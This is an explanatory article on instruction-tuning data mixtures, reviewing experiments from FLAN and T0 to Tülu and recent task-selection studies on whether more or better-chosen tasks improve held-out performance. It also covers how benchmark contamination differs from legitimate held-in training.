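# Do instruction-tuning data mixtures improve reasoning and instruction-following, and how can contamination be told from generalisation?

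## What is an instruction-tuning mixture, and when is a test task unseen?

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is, given the text so far. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, developers adjust the model's parameters until it predicts an enormous body of general text well. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) used up to 5.9 trillion tokens at this stage. The result is a base model, which continues text rather than doing what someone asks. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

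The usual remedy is instruction tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning of the base model on pairs of requests and good responses. It takes much less data than pre-training. *OPT-IML* (Iyer, Lin and colleagues, 2022) instruction-tuned Meta's OPT models on about 2 billion tokens, or 0.6% of the amount used in pre-training.

Researchers test whether the tuning helped by running the model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule. A higher score after tuning may mean that the model has become more capable in general, that the training was aimed at that test, or that the test questions leaked into the training data. The first step in telling these apart is to examine what the training data contained and how similar it was to the test.

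### Training on the response only

Take a record whose request is "What is the capital of Norway?" and whose response is "Oslo". The training software joins the two into one sequence, with markers showing where the request ends and the response begins, and a further marker for the end of the response. The model reads the whole sequence, but only the response counts towards the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, a comparison of twelve instruction datasets, use a loss equivalent to this:

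$$L = -\sum_j m_j \log p_\theta(t_j \mid t_{<j})$$

Here $t_j$ is the $j$-th token, $t_{<j}$ is everything before it, $\theta$ is the model's parameters, and the mask $m_j$ is 1 for tokens of the response and 0 for tokens of the request. Suppose the model gives "Oslo" a probability of 0.5 and the end marker 0.9. The loss is then $-\ln 0.5 - \ln 0.9 \approx 0.80$, and the tokens of the request add nothing to it. Each training step adjusts the parameters to raise those two probabilities.

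Requests are masked because the model's job is to answer them, not predict them. Computing loss on the request wastes training signal and can lead the model to memorise prompts, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The pipelines in *ZGCM-1* (2026) and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) still mask the user's side of the conversation. With this masking, a test question that contaminates the instruction-tuning data trains the model far more directly on the answer than on the wording of the question.

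### What goes into a mixture

No single dataset covers everything people ask for, so developers combine several. The mixture is the set of datasets and the share of each. The datasets come from three kinds of source.

Task collections are the oldest kind of instruction-tuning data. They take many existing datasets, each built for a single language-processing task such as translation, summarisation or sentiment classification, and rewrite them as instructions, usually by template. The best known are FLAN and Super-NaturalInstructions. Both include questions from COPA, a dataset about causes and effects. In FLAN, one request is "The terrorist set off the bomb. What is the effect?", followed by two options, and the correct response is "The bomb exploded." Super-NaturalInstructions puts a long definition of the task before the same question, and the correct response is the digit 1. The two records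 require the same knowledge but train a model to answer in quite different ways.

Human-written instruction data consists of requests and responses that people wrote for instruction tuning. Dolly has about 15,000 such records, and No Robots, written by expert annotators, has 9,500. Volunteers wrote Open Assistant. In one of its records, the request is for configuration code that sets up a group of Amazon cloud servers behind a load balancer, and the response is a friendly opening line followed by the code. In the versions Wang and colleagues used, Open Assistant responses were on average nearly seven times as long as FLAN responses.

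Model-generated data comes from an existing language model. Alpaca, an early example with 52,002 records, was generated with OpenAI's Davinci-003. One Alpaca record, which also appears in the dataset *day03 instruct blend*, pairs a request for a web service that artificial intelligence could automate with a response proposing a customer support chatbot. Later developers control the generation more closely. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o one of about 250,000 short character descriptions at a time and had it write a maths problem, a coding problem or a precise instruction to suit that character. Some datasets fall into more than one category, such as WildChat, which combines requests from real users with responses from a model.

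A dataset's share is its fraction of the training examples, and developers set it by sampling. Lambert and colleagues cut OpenMathInstruct 2 from almost 22 million problems to 50,000, and repeated 24 hand-written records until they had 240. Recent mixtures still include old task collections such as FLAN, but in small proportions. FLAN supplied 9.6% of the 939,344 prompts in Lambert and colleagues' final mixture, while Open Assistant and No Robots together supplied under 2% and the character-based maths problems 23%. A year later, FLAN made up about 4% of the 2.15 million prompts in the instruct mixture for Olmo 3.

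The simplest sampling rule draws from each dataset in proportion to its size, which lets the biggest ones swamp the rest. A common correction is a cap. With $n_i$ examples in dataset $i$ and a cap $K$, the chance of drawing from that dataset is

$$p_i = \frac{\min(n_i, K)}{\sum_k \min(n_k, K)}$$

With no cap, a dataset of 100,000 examples appears a hundred times as often as one of 1,000. With the cap of 4,096 examples that Iyer and colleagues chose, it appears about four times as often. Even with the cap, Super-NaturalInstructions has so many tasks that it would have made up 71% of the examples, against 5% for FLAN, and might have biased the model towards its own format. Iyer and colleagues therefore set the shares of whole collections by hand, giving Super-NaturalInstructions 25% and FLAN 20%.

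Measuring a dataset's share of the mixture by number of examples can mislead, though, because the training loss is computed only on response text, and FLAN responses are short. In Wang and colleagues' data, Open Assistant had about a third as many records as FLAN but at least twice as much response text.

### What usually follows

Instruction tuning is rarely the last step. In many pipelines, preference tuning comes next. Developers show the model pairs of responses and train it to favour the better one, commonly with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Reinforcement learning on checkable answers often follows. The model writes its own responses, and a program rewards those it can verify as correct, for example by checking the final number. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, still use the order of instruction tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning.

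These later stages can change scores more than the mixture does. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model scored 65.1 on the MATH benchmark after instruction tuning, 79.6 after DPO and 87.3 after the final stage. So a released model's score is weak evidence about its instruction-tuning data, unless someone also tested the model right after instruction tuning. Benchmark material can also reach a model through the later stages. For instance, the reinforcement-learning data in *OLMo-Detect* (2026) combine the training sets of two maths benchmarks with constraints in the style of an instruction-following benchmark.

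### The benchmarks that recur

- MMLU: multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary to professional level.
- GSM8K: grade-school maths word problems, with a training set and a separate test set.
- MATH: harder problems from school mathematics competitions, again with a training set.
- BIG-Bench Hard (BBH): 23 tasks, many of them reasoning puzzles, on which an earlier Google model, PaLM, fell short of human raters.
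- HumanEval: Python functions to write from a short description, which tests then run.
- MBPP: basic Python exercises, such as flattening a nested list.
- IFEval: instructions whose fulfilment a program can check, such as "your answer should contain exactly 3 paragraphs".
- AlpacaEval: 805 open-ended requests, on which a GPT-4 judge compares the model's response with a reference model's.

Several of these benchmarks leave current models little room to improve. Olmo 3.1 Think, an open model with 32 billion parameters, scores 96.2 on MATH and 93.8 on IFEval. These benchmarks matter here because most of the experiments on mixtures and on contamination used them.

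### How far the test lies from the training data

Suppose a test contains this problem: "A baker fills 7 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 50 rolls. How many are left?" The answer is 34. Training data can have five levels of similarity to this problem.

| Distance | What the training data would contain | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The same question | The baker problem word for word, with the answer 34 | Contamination |
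| A paraphrase | "Seven trays hold a dozen rolls apiece. After 50 sales, how many rolls remain?" | Contamination |
| Another question from the same dataset | "Two adults pay $18 each for a train ticket and three children pay half price. What is the total?" | Legitimate; "fully supervised" in OPT-IML |
| Another dataset of the same task type | From a different maths collection: "A car covers 150 km in 2.5 hours. Is its average speed (a) 50, (b) 60 or (c) 75 km/h?" | Legitimate; "partially supervised" |
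| A task type absent from training | No maths at all, only (say) film reviews to label as positive or negative | Legitimate; "fully held-out" |

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close equivalents, in any of a model's training data. Verbatim copies are the clearest case, but definitions have widened over the years to include paraphrases. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) puts rephrased questions in a separate category, syntactic contamination, and *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work that also counts synonym swaps and translations.

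Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, go further and define a duplicate by its function. A training example is a semantic duplicate of a test question if learning to solve the example is enough to solve the question, however different the two look. For example, they found a duplicate of the MBPP exercise on flattening a nested list. The function in the training text calls itself on each inner list, whereas the benchmark's solution keeps a stack of lists still to unpack. The two share very little wording, so a search for copied phrases would probably miss the match.

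Under the functional definition, even an ordinary practice problem can arguably count as a duplicate. If the rolls become apples and the 7, 12 and 50 become 9, 15 and 40, anyone who can solve the new problem can solve the old one. But a training set for grade-school arithmetic will inevitably contain many multiply-then-subtract problems, and hardly anyone calls using it cheating. The definition seems to suit programming exercises, where each problem tends to have its own trick, better than school arithmetic, where a few patterns recur. The line between a paraphrase and another question from the same dataset is blurred, so any estimate of how much contamination exists depends on where the researchers drew it.

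Researchers also disagree about whether test questions without their answers count as contamination. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley, 2024) defines contamination as leakage that gives a signal for the correct answer to at least one test example. Under this definition, paraphrases count and answers alone can count, but questions alone generally do not. Other researchers count questions alone as well. The wider definition seems safer for an audit, because someone who finds a question in a web crawl can seldom be sure that the answer isn't on another page.

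Iyer and colleagues supplied the standard terms for the other three distances. They gathered 1,991 tasks from eight collections, sorted them into more than 100 categories, and divided them to test generalisation at three levels. A fully supervised task is one the model trained on, tested with new examples. A partially supervised task is new, but the training data included other tasks from its category. A fully held-out task comes from a category absent from the training data. Fully supervised tasks are more commonly called held-in, and the other two kinds held-out, or unseen. Iyer and colleagues also kept training and test tasks from sharing a data source, because different tasks, such as question answering and question rewriting, can draw on the same underlying examples.

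All three levels are legitimate learning, but they are not equally informative. Palavalli and colleagues do not count fine-tuning on a task's own training set as contamination, but they add that it may undercut a claim of "zero-shot" performance, meaning performance with no training on that task. A model fine-tuned on the GSM8K training set can earn a legitimate GSM8K score, but that score is weak evidence about whether its reasoning improved on other tasks. The fully held-out level provides the best evidence about that.

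A benchmark's level depends partly on how a paper classifies its tasks. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) classes MMLU as held-out because it was not among the paper's 1,836 fine-tuning tasks, while Iyer and colleagues class it as partially supervised. Neither is wrong, but a gain on MMLU after training on dozens of question-answering datasets is weaker evidence of generalisation than the label "held-out" suggests. "Unseen" can also have a different meaning. Lambert and colleagues use it for evaluations whose scores they did not look at while developing Tülu 3. This guards against tuning decisions to the test, but the training data could still contain similar tasks.

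All of these labels describe only the fine-tuning data. A task type that is missing from the mixture may be common in the pre-training text, so a model can have practised a fully held-out task many times before instruction tuning. Some developers now include such tasks on purpose. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, added instruction data and written-out reasoning to a late phase of Olmo 3's base training.

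## Does training on more tasks improve performance on held-out tasks?

Training on more tasks improves performance on held-out tasks on average. Between 2021 and 2023, several research groups tuned models on increasingly large task collections, and scores rose on types of task that the collections left out. But an average gain can hide individual tasks that do harm, so these experiments do not show that a mixture should include every available task, as many developers concluded. Siboni and Rostami (2026) measured such harm directly in *A Helps B While B Hurts A*. In one case, one type of task cancelled nearly all the benefit of six others.

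### Withholding a whole type of task

Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) set the pattern for later experiments in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. They started from LaMDA-PT, a Google base model with 137 billion parameters, and gathered 62 existing datasets. They wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset. A few templates reversed the task, so a dataset for judging film reviews also produced requests to write a film review. They called the tuned model FLAN.

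Wei and colleagues then sorted the datasets into twelve clusters by type of task and tested the model only on clusters missing from its training. Before testing natural language inference, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, they removed every inference dataset from the mixture. They also removed the paraphrase datasets, because deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing is so close to inference. They tuned a separate copy of the model for each cluster they tested, leaving that cluster out of its training. By the levels in OPT-IML, these tests count as fully held-out.

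FLAN outscored GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, on 20 of 25 datasets when neither had worked examples in its prompt. But GPT-3 also had different pre-training, so the comparison with LaMDA-PT, FLAN's untuned base model, is more informative. Instruction tuning improved LaMDA-PT on most datasets, and it worked best on inference, question answering and translation. It helped much less on seven datasets for common sense and coreference (working out what a pronoun refers to), where FLAN beat the untuned model on only three. Wei and colleagues suggest that instructions add little on these datasets because the task is to finish a sentence, which a base model already does.

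That exception suggests that much of the gain came from learning to act on a request. Another of their tests supports this. They tuned the model on the same data without instructions, so that it saw "The dog runs." and learned to produce "Le chien court." with no mention of translation. In another version, they replaced the instruction with the dataset's name. Both versions scored well below FLAN on held-out clusters, so practice on many tasks was not enough by itself to produce FLAN's results.

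Wei and colleagues tested whether the number of tasks mattered by withholding three task clusters and training on between one and seven of the others. They added clusters in a fixed order, starting with the one that had the most datasets. Average accuracy on the withheld clusters rose with each addition except sentiment analysis, which made almost no difference, and showed no sign of levelling off. Because the clusters were added in only one order, the experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from the number of clusters and how much from the particular clusters added. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that it could not show which cluster helped most.

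The benefit also depended on model size. Tuning substantially raised held-out accuracy in models with 68 billion and 137 billion parameters but lowered it in models with 8 billion or fewer. Wei and colleagues suggested that learning roughly 40 tasks had used up the small models' capacity, leaving them worse at new tasks.

### Small models that did improve

A month later, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) reported the opposite for small models in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*. They tuned an 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5 to make T0. They used a single model for all the tests, rather than tuning a new copy for each, and withheld four types of task from its training: inference, coreference, sentence completion and word-sense disambiguation, which asks what a word means in its context. T0 beat the untuned T5 on every held-out dataset, and matched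 or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 with about a sixteenth of the parameters. A 3-billion-parameter version also improved on its base model.

Sanh and colleagues offered two possible reasons why T0 gained at 3 billion parameters when FLAN lost at 8 billion, but did not test them separately. The first is that T0's base model, T5, had spent most of its pre-training filling gaps in text, whereas FLAN's, LaMDA-PT, had only learned to continue it. The second is that T0's prompts were more varied, written by thirty-six contributors who were encouraged to be creative. In one prompt, for example, an administrator of the website Quora asks whether two posts can be merged.

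Later results from Longpre and colleagues count against the idea that small models run out of capacity. They tuned five sizes of T5, and only the smallest stopped improving on held-out tasks before reaching the full set of over 1,800 training tasks. But all five share T5's pre-training, so pre-training may still explain why FLAN's small models fared worse.

Training T0 on more varied prompts improved its performance even without new datasets. With one prompt per dataset, it already did substantially better than the untuned model. Raising the average to 5.7 prompts per dataset increased median accuracy on 8 of the 11 held-out datasets, and adding prompts that reversed the task increased it further on 9 of the 11.

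Sanh and colleagues then increased the number of training datasets from 39 to 49 to 55, and median accuracy on five held-out inference datasets rose each time. The larger mixtures were also closer to the test, so these gains are not clean evidence that training on more tasks helps. Sanh and colleagues had originally withheld sentence completion partly because it might be too similar to inference, but by the 55-dataset version, inference was the only one of the four withheld task types still missing from training.

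The wording of the test prompt can affect scores as much as the training data does. On HellaSwag, a sentence-completion benchmark, T0's median score was 33.65% with instructions in the prompt and 57.93% without them. A low score on a held-out task may therefore mean that the prompt suits the model badly, and some apparent gains in ability may come from a better match between prompt and model.

### From 62 datasets to more than 1,800 tasks

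In 2022 the task collections grew roughly thirtyfold. Super-NaturalInstructions, from Yizhong Wang, Swaroop Mishra and colleagues, had 1,613 tasks. Hyung Won Chung and colleagues then tuned Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM on 1,836 tasks to make Flan-PaLM. Their mixture included the original FLAN, the datasets behind T0, and Super-NaturalInstructions.

It also included chain-of-thought data, in which the response gives its reasoning steps before the answer. Chung and colleagues found that tuning without such data damaged the model's reasoning, no matter how many other tasks the mixture contained. Longpre and colleagues ran a similar test on a 3-billion-parameter T5, removing one feature of the Flan Collection at a time. The scores below come from prompts with a few worked examples.

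| Training mixture | Held-in tasks | MMLU | BBH with chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Flan Collection | 74.8 | 52.4 | 35.2 |
| Without chain-of-thought data | 73.2 | 46.9 | 12.0 |
| Without turned-around tasks | 74.1 | 41.2 | 13.0 |
| Without balancing the sources | 73.1 | 45.8 | 15.4 |
| Without worked examples in training prompts | 62.2 | 38.7 | 23.3 |

Removing the chain-of-thought data lowered held-in scores by less than 2 points but cut the score on BBH with written-out reasoning by two thirds, a loss that testing only on held-in tasks would have largely missed. The BBH score probably fell because large numbers of examples with very short answers train a model to answer at once. The turned-around tasks add variety without a new data source by reusing existing data, for instance by giving the model an answer and asking for the question. Removing them had almost no effect on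 held-in tasks but lowered the MMLU score by 11 points.

Training on a mix of prompts with and without worked examples also helped. Putting worked examples in as little as 5% of the training prompts greatly improved scores on test prompts that had none. This surprised Longpre and colleagues, who had expected a small model to improve on one kind of prompt only by getting worse on the other.

Longpre and colleagues drew random subsets of the collection, from 8 tasks up to all of them. Performance on MMLU rose log-linearly, meaning that each doubling of the number of tasks added about the same amount. Going from 900 tasks to 1,800 therefore helped about as much as going from 8 to 16. Held-in scores peaked at around 200 tasks and then declined, though less in larger models. Random sampling improves on the FLAN and T0 experiments, in which people chose the data added to each larger mixture. The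 results are good evidence that a typical extra task from this collection helps on MMLU, although the collection already contains plenty of question answering.

The typical task is a poor guide to any particular one, though. Longpre and colleagues also started from an equally weighted mixture of six sources and left out one source at a time:

- Without Super-NaturalInstructions, which supplied most of the tasks, MMLU fell by only half a point, and the scores on held-in and chain-of-thought tasks rose slightly.
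- Without the chain-of-thought datasets, of which there were far fewer, the score on chain-of-thought tasks fell from 41.4 to 29.1.

The gap is just as clear when the same T5 is trained on each collection alone. With no worked examples in the prompt, the model trained on the original FLAN scored 41.4 on MMLU and 28.1 on BBH. The model trained on Super-NaturalInstructions, which has about 26 times as many tasks, scored 35.6 and 10.4. Part of the difference may come from Super-NaturalInstructions' unusual format, as Iyer and colleagues also suspected. The two collections also define a "task" differently, so the ratio is rough. Even so, these scores are hard to reconcile with the idea that the number of tasks matters most. Longpre and colleagues warned against expecting further gains from more tasks without attention to their diversity and quality.

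### Why a rising average does not justify adding every task

Suppose a model's accuracy on a held-out task starts at 20%, and three training sources are available. Source A adds 6 points, source B adds 2, and source C subtracts 5. If the effects are additive, the seven possible mixtures score as follows.

| Number of sources | Accuracy of each mixture | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: 26, B: 22, C: 15 | 21 |
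| 2 | A and B: 28, A and C: 21, B and C: 17 | 22 |
| 3 | A, B and C: 23 | 23 |

Average accuracy rises by one point for each additional source, which is the average of the three effects, (6 + 2 − 5)/3 = 1. But the largest mixture is not the best, since dropping C raises accuracy from 23% to 28%.

Siboni and Rostami prove a general version of this. They model accuracy on a target task $T$, after training on a set of sources $M$, as

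$$y_T(M) = \mu_T + \sum_S \beta_{S \to T}\, z_S + \varepsilon$$

Here $\mu_T$ is the starting level, $\beta_{S \to T}$ is the effect of source $S$ on the target, $z_S$ is 1 if the mixture contains $S$ and 0 otherwise, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the model leaves unexplained. To ask whether the number of sources matters in itself, one would add a term $\gamma d$, where $d$ is the number of sources and $\gamma$ is a bonus for each one. But $d$ is just the sum of all the $z_S$. So for any number $c$,

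$$\sum_S (\beta_{S \to T} + c)\, z_S + (\gamma - c)\, d = \sum_S \beta_{S \to T}\, z_S + \gamma d$$

Raising every source effect by $c$ and lowering the bonus per source by $c$ changes no prediction. In the example, setting $c = -1$ changes the source effects to +5, +1 and −6 and adds a bonus of one point for every source in the mixture, but all seven accuracies in the table stay the same. No amount of data from such mixtures can therefore show whether the bonus exists. The data do determine the differences between sources, such as A's 4-point advantage over B.

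The same lemma implies that a straight line fitted to accuracy against the number of sources has a slope equal to a weighted average of the source effects. The weights are equal if every source appears equally often at every mixture size. Longpre and colleagues' random subsets come close to that condition, so their rising curve is evidence that the average task helps, though some of the 1,800 tasks may still reduce accuracy.

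### Measuring the effect of each task

Finding harmful tasks requires estimating the effects one by one, which Siboni and Rostami did with 751 fine-tuning runs. They used GPT-5-mini to turn passages from 110 research papers on motor control and its disorders into eight types of task. Three require reasoning: explaining a cause, answering a "multi-hop" question that combines two pieces of evidence, and criticising a study's methods. The others are definitions, filling in blanks, matching terms, and two kinds of multiple choice. Because all eight types come from the same papers, they differ mainly in what they ask the model to do. In earlier studies of transfer between language tasks, each training task came from a separate dataset, so subject matter and type of task changed together.

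Every run used 6,000 training examples, split equally among the chosen sources, and left out the target task. Without a fixed total, a mixture with more tasks would usually also have more data. The main runs tuned Qwen3-32B and Mistral-24B on the 88 oldest papers and tested them on the 22 newest. Siboni and Rostami repeated the experiment on Qwen3-32B with PubMed abstracts about cancer immunotherapy, and ran a smaller version on four smaller Qwen3 models.

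They then compared two models for predicting a mixture's accuracy, one based on which sources it contained and the other on how many. For each mixture, they fitted both models to all the other mixtures and predicted the accuracy of the one left out. The table gives the share of the variation in accuracy that each model explained.

| Model and text | Which sources | How many sources |
|---|---|---|
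| Qwen3-32B, motor control | 77% | 11% |
| Mistral-24B, motor control | 75% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B, PubMed abstracts | 56% | 15% |

The first model has more parameters, but the comparison is fair because it tests predictions on mixtures that were not used for fitting. Letting the second model assign a separate value to each number of sources made its predictions worse. Adding interactions between pairs of sources to the additive model raised the explained share to about 84% on the motor-control papers but did not help on PubMed.

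Siboni and Rostami report each effect relative to an average source, like the +5, +1 and −6 in the example. On Qwen3-32B, replacing an average source with definitions raised accuracy on multi-hop questions by 5.3 points. Multi-hop questions lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.2 points relative to an average source, and adding them to a mixture lowered it by 1.9 points in absolute terms. Clear reversals of sign like this occurred in 3 of 28 task pairs on Qwen3-32B, 4 on Mistral-24B and none on PubMed. More often, the effects in the two directions differed in size, in 14, 13 and 9 pairs respectively.

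This is a problem for developers who choose training data by its similarity to the target, because one task is exactly as similar to another as the other is to it. Siboni and Rostami tested a similarity-based selector on the multi-hop questions and critiques from the motor-control papers. It did 3 to 16 points worse than their own choice and sometimes picked the most harmful source.

The most striking result was on multi-hop questions with Qwen3-32B. The untuned model answered 20% correctly. Training on all seven other tasks raised this to 22%, while training on just four of them (definitions, causal explanations, term matching and filling in blanks) raised it to 34%. Before these runs, Siboni and Rostami had written down a prediction that the four-task mixture would beat the seven-task mixture by 9.9 points. The actual difference over three repetitions was 11.9 points, with a 95% interval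 from 7.0 to 16.8.

Most of that difference came from the methodological critiques. A mixture of the six other sources scored 32%, and adding critiques lowered the score to 22%. Among smaller mixtures, accuracy generally rose with the number of sources, from an average of about 25% with one source to 28% with five. Siboni and Rostami do not know why the critiques lowered accuracy.

Their other predictions were mostly good too. Across eight combinations of model, text and target, the selected mixture beat the full mixture six times, and the predictions were off by 2.3 points on average. Predictions based on the number of sources were off by 9.3 points, which is worse than assuming no difference. The mixtures selected for Qwen3-32B also beat the full mixture in 11 of 12 tests on four smaller model sizes.

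The general lesson applies to a collection like FLAN, since the lemma holds for any collection, but the specific effects may not. The effects had a correlation of 0.88 between Qwen3-32B and Mistral-24B, but only 0.28 to 0.55 between the motor-control papers and the PubMed abstracts. Some of that disagreement may be noise, because the PubMed test was much smaller, but it is still unsafe to assume that critiques would hurt multi-hop reasoning elsewhere. The models had also been instruction-tuned before the experiment began, so the runs show how a tuned model adapts to a narrow field rather than how a base model learns to follow instructions.

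The scoring is also weak. For explanations, definitions, multi-hop questions and critiques, a program converted each answer and a reference answer by GPT-5-mini into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and marked the answer correct if the similarity exceeded 0.85. No person checked the answers. A wrong answer could pass if its wording was close to the reference, and answers of several sentences had two chances to reach the threshold. On Mistral-24B's critiques, 94% of answers from the full mixture had more than one sentence, against 0.2% from the selected mixture. When Siboni and Rostami looked only at one-sentence answers, two smaller effects vanished or reversed, but the two largest gains, both on multi-hop questions, barely changed, so the multi-hop result is more reliable than the rest.

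Because the budget is fixed, narrowing a mixture from seven sources to four also raises the number of examples per source from about 857 to 1,500. These extra examples may also explain some of the gain, but probably not all of it, because mixtures of three sources chosen by similarity had at least as many examples per source and still did worse on multi-hop questions and critiques.

On tasks other than the target, models trained on the selected mixtures scored an average of 2.4 points lower than models trained on the full ones. That loss is worth accepting for someone who cares about one kind of question, but it may not be for a general assistant, which has no single target. This is the best remaining argument for broad mixtures.

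The best number of tasks may also depend on how much data there is. *Empirical Analysis of Task Mixture Effects in Small-scale Instruction Tuning* (Jung and Jung, 2026) compared 51 mixtures of five tasks: programming, maths problems, history questions, grammar correction and creative writing. One or two tasks worked best with small datasets, and three with larger ones. Programming and maths worked well together, while programming and creative writing interfered with each other. Siboni and Rostami point out that the trend could equally come from an average source effect that changes with the budget, so the trend does not establish an ideal number of tasks. Jung and Jung also tested on the same five tasks they trained on, so their results are more relevant to held-in than held-out performance.

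### Selecting tasks with a benchmark

Researchers have recently begun using old task collections for reinforcement learning. In *SUPERNOVA*, Suvarna, Phan and colleagues (2026) took 83 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions and had GPT-5-mini rewrite them as questions whose answers a program can check. They trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on each task separately and ranked the tasks by the model's score on a subset of BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH). BBEH is a harder successor to BBH and has 23 reasoning tasks.

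The choice of task made a large difference. The model scored 13.9% after training on the worst task and 21.5% after training on the best. Several tasks made it score lower than it did with no training. As in Siboni and Rostami's experiments, similarity between a training task and the benchmark was a poor predictor of how much the task helped.

Suvarna and colleagues also varied how many of the top tasks went into the mixture, and their results do not consistently favour small or large mixtures. When they ranked tasks by overall score, a mixture of the top two scored 21.7% and a mixture of the top sixteen scored 18.3%. The larger mixture did better when they instead selected the top training tasks for each of the 23 BBEH tasks separately. Taking the top one for each gave a mixture of 16 different tasks, which scored 18.3%. Taking the top two gave 31 different tasks and their best score, 22.8%.

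In *SUPERNOVA*, Suvarna and colleagues selected training tasks using one subset of BBEH and reported results on the remaining questions, so no reported question influenced the selection. But the remaining questions come from the same 23 tasks, and the winning selection rule chose training data for each of those tasks individually. A gain on them therefore shows that the selection works on new questions of the same kinds, but is weaker evidence of better reasoning in general. The detailed results also favour the method, because they cover only 13 of the 23 tasks, which Suvarna and colleagues picked because the gains there were substantial. On those 13 tasks, the 4-billion-parameter model rose from 25.8% to 46.8%.

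Four benchmarks that played no part in the selection provide a better test. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the gains were largest on the ones most like BBEH:

- BBH, its easier predecessor, rose from 52.4% to 81.5%.
- ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles, rose from 34.4% to 49.4%. BBEH has a task of such puzzles too.
- MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, rose from 55.3% to 56.2%.
- MATH500, a subset of MATH, fell from 71.9% to 71.4%.

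That pattern suggests that the small model improved mostly on the kinds of problem used to select the training tasks. The 4-billion-parameter model provides better evidence of general improvement, as it gained 4.8 points on MMLU-Pro and 3.8 on MATH500. However, MMLU-Pro may not be entirely independent of the training data, because one selected task seems, from its name, to come from MMLU's formal-logic questions.

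All these scores also count a question as solved if any of eight attempts is correct. Random guessing would be counted as solving a yes-or-no question more than 99% of the time. Some of the gain could therefore come from more varied answers rather than better reasoning.

Testing every task with its own training run takes a lot of compute, and automatic mixture optimisers try to find good proportions with less. *DynamixSFT* (Shin, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the mixture during training. It estimates how much each dataset would improve the model at that moment and draws more from the most useful ones, while staying close to the original proportions. On the 16 datasets of the second Tülu mixture, this improved performance by up to 2.2% across ten benchmarks. *ADAPT* (Kadasi, Upperwal and Singh, 2025) learns the shares of 20 types of task for a fixed number of training tokens, and reports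 results on 11 outside benchmarks that are competitive with simpler ways of dividing the data. Other optimisers search with small models and use large training runs only for the most promising mixtures. Gains from reweighting a general mixture are modest next to the 12 points that Siboni and Rostami found on multi-hop questions. This is to be expected, because a task that hurts one benchmark may help another, so there is less to gain on an average over many benchmarks.

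## What happens when human-written instructions are mixed with task collections?

A model tuned on both human-written instructions and task collections usually keeps much of what each source teaches, but it rarely beats a model tuned only on the best source for a given benchmark. Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test in 2023. On all six of their benchmarks, the model tuned on the mixture scored below the best model tuned on a single dataset. It still had a higher average than any single-dataset model, because each of those did very badly on at least one benchmark.

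### The Tülu experiment

Wang and colleagues tuned the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, a family of base models from Meta, separately on each of twelve datasets. They also tuned it on a "human mixture" of four: Dolly, Open Assistant, FLAN V2 (the newer Flan Collection) and CoT, a chain-of-thought dataset taken from the same collection. The mixture had about 250,000 records, four fifths of them from the two Flan Collection datasets.

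A second, larger mixture added about 240,000 records with responses from AI models. Most of these records came from ShareGPT, a set of chatbot conversations that users had posted online. Wang and colleagues named the models trained on the larger mixture Tülu.

The GSM8K and BBH scores in the table come from prompts that had the model write out its reasoning. The AlpacaEval score is the model's win rate, in per cent, against OpenAI's Davinci-003.

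| Training data (13B model) | GSM8K | BBH | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.5 | 39.3 | not tested |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| FLAN V2 | 20.0 | 40.8 | 3.2 |
| CoT | 40.0 | 41.9 | 6.0 |
| Dolly | 18.0 | 28.4 | 13.7 |
| Open Assistant | 15.0 | 39.6 | 58.1 |
| ShareGPT | 27.0 | 40.4 | 70.5 |
| Human mixture | 38.5 | 39.6 | 35.0 |
| Human mixture plus model-generated data | 40.5 | 43.3 | 56.5 |

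The other three benchmarks were MMLU, HumanEval and TyDiQA, a set of reading questions in eleven languages. On MMLU, the human mixture kept nearly all the gain from FLAN V2, scoring 50.2 against 50.6 for FLAN V2 alone and 42.3 for the base model. On HumanEval, it scored 25.0, below both Open Assistant (31.9) and the base model (28.6), so mixing in the task collections left the model worse at programming than no tuning.

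The human mixture averaged 39.2 across all six benchmarks, compared with 36.9 for Open Assistant, its best component. This supports mixing datasets, but not using human-written data in particular, because ShareGPT alone averaged 42.0 and the larger mixture averaged 45.2.

### The GSM8K gain is probably held-in

The human mixture raised the GSM8K score by 24 points to 38.5, but nearly all of that gain seems to come from the CoT data, which gave 40.0 by itself. The 1.5-point difference between the two scores isn't meaningful, since Wang and colleagues scored only 200 of the 1,319 test questions and the difference is just three questions.

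The CoT data almost certainly includes GSM8K's training set. *The CoT Collection* (Kim, Joo and colleagues, 2023) lists the nine public datasets with written-out reasoning that the Flan Collection and similar projects relied on, including GSM8K. Training on it makes GSM8K a held-in task, so the 24 points are weak evidence of better reasoning in general. This is not contamination, because Wang and colleagues tested on the separate test set.

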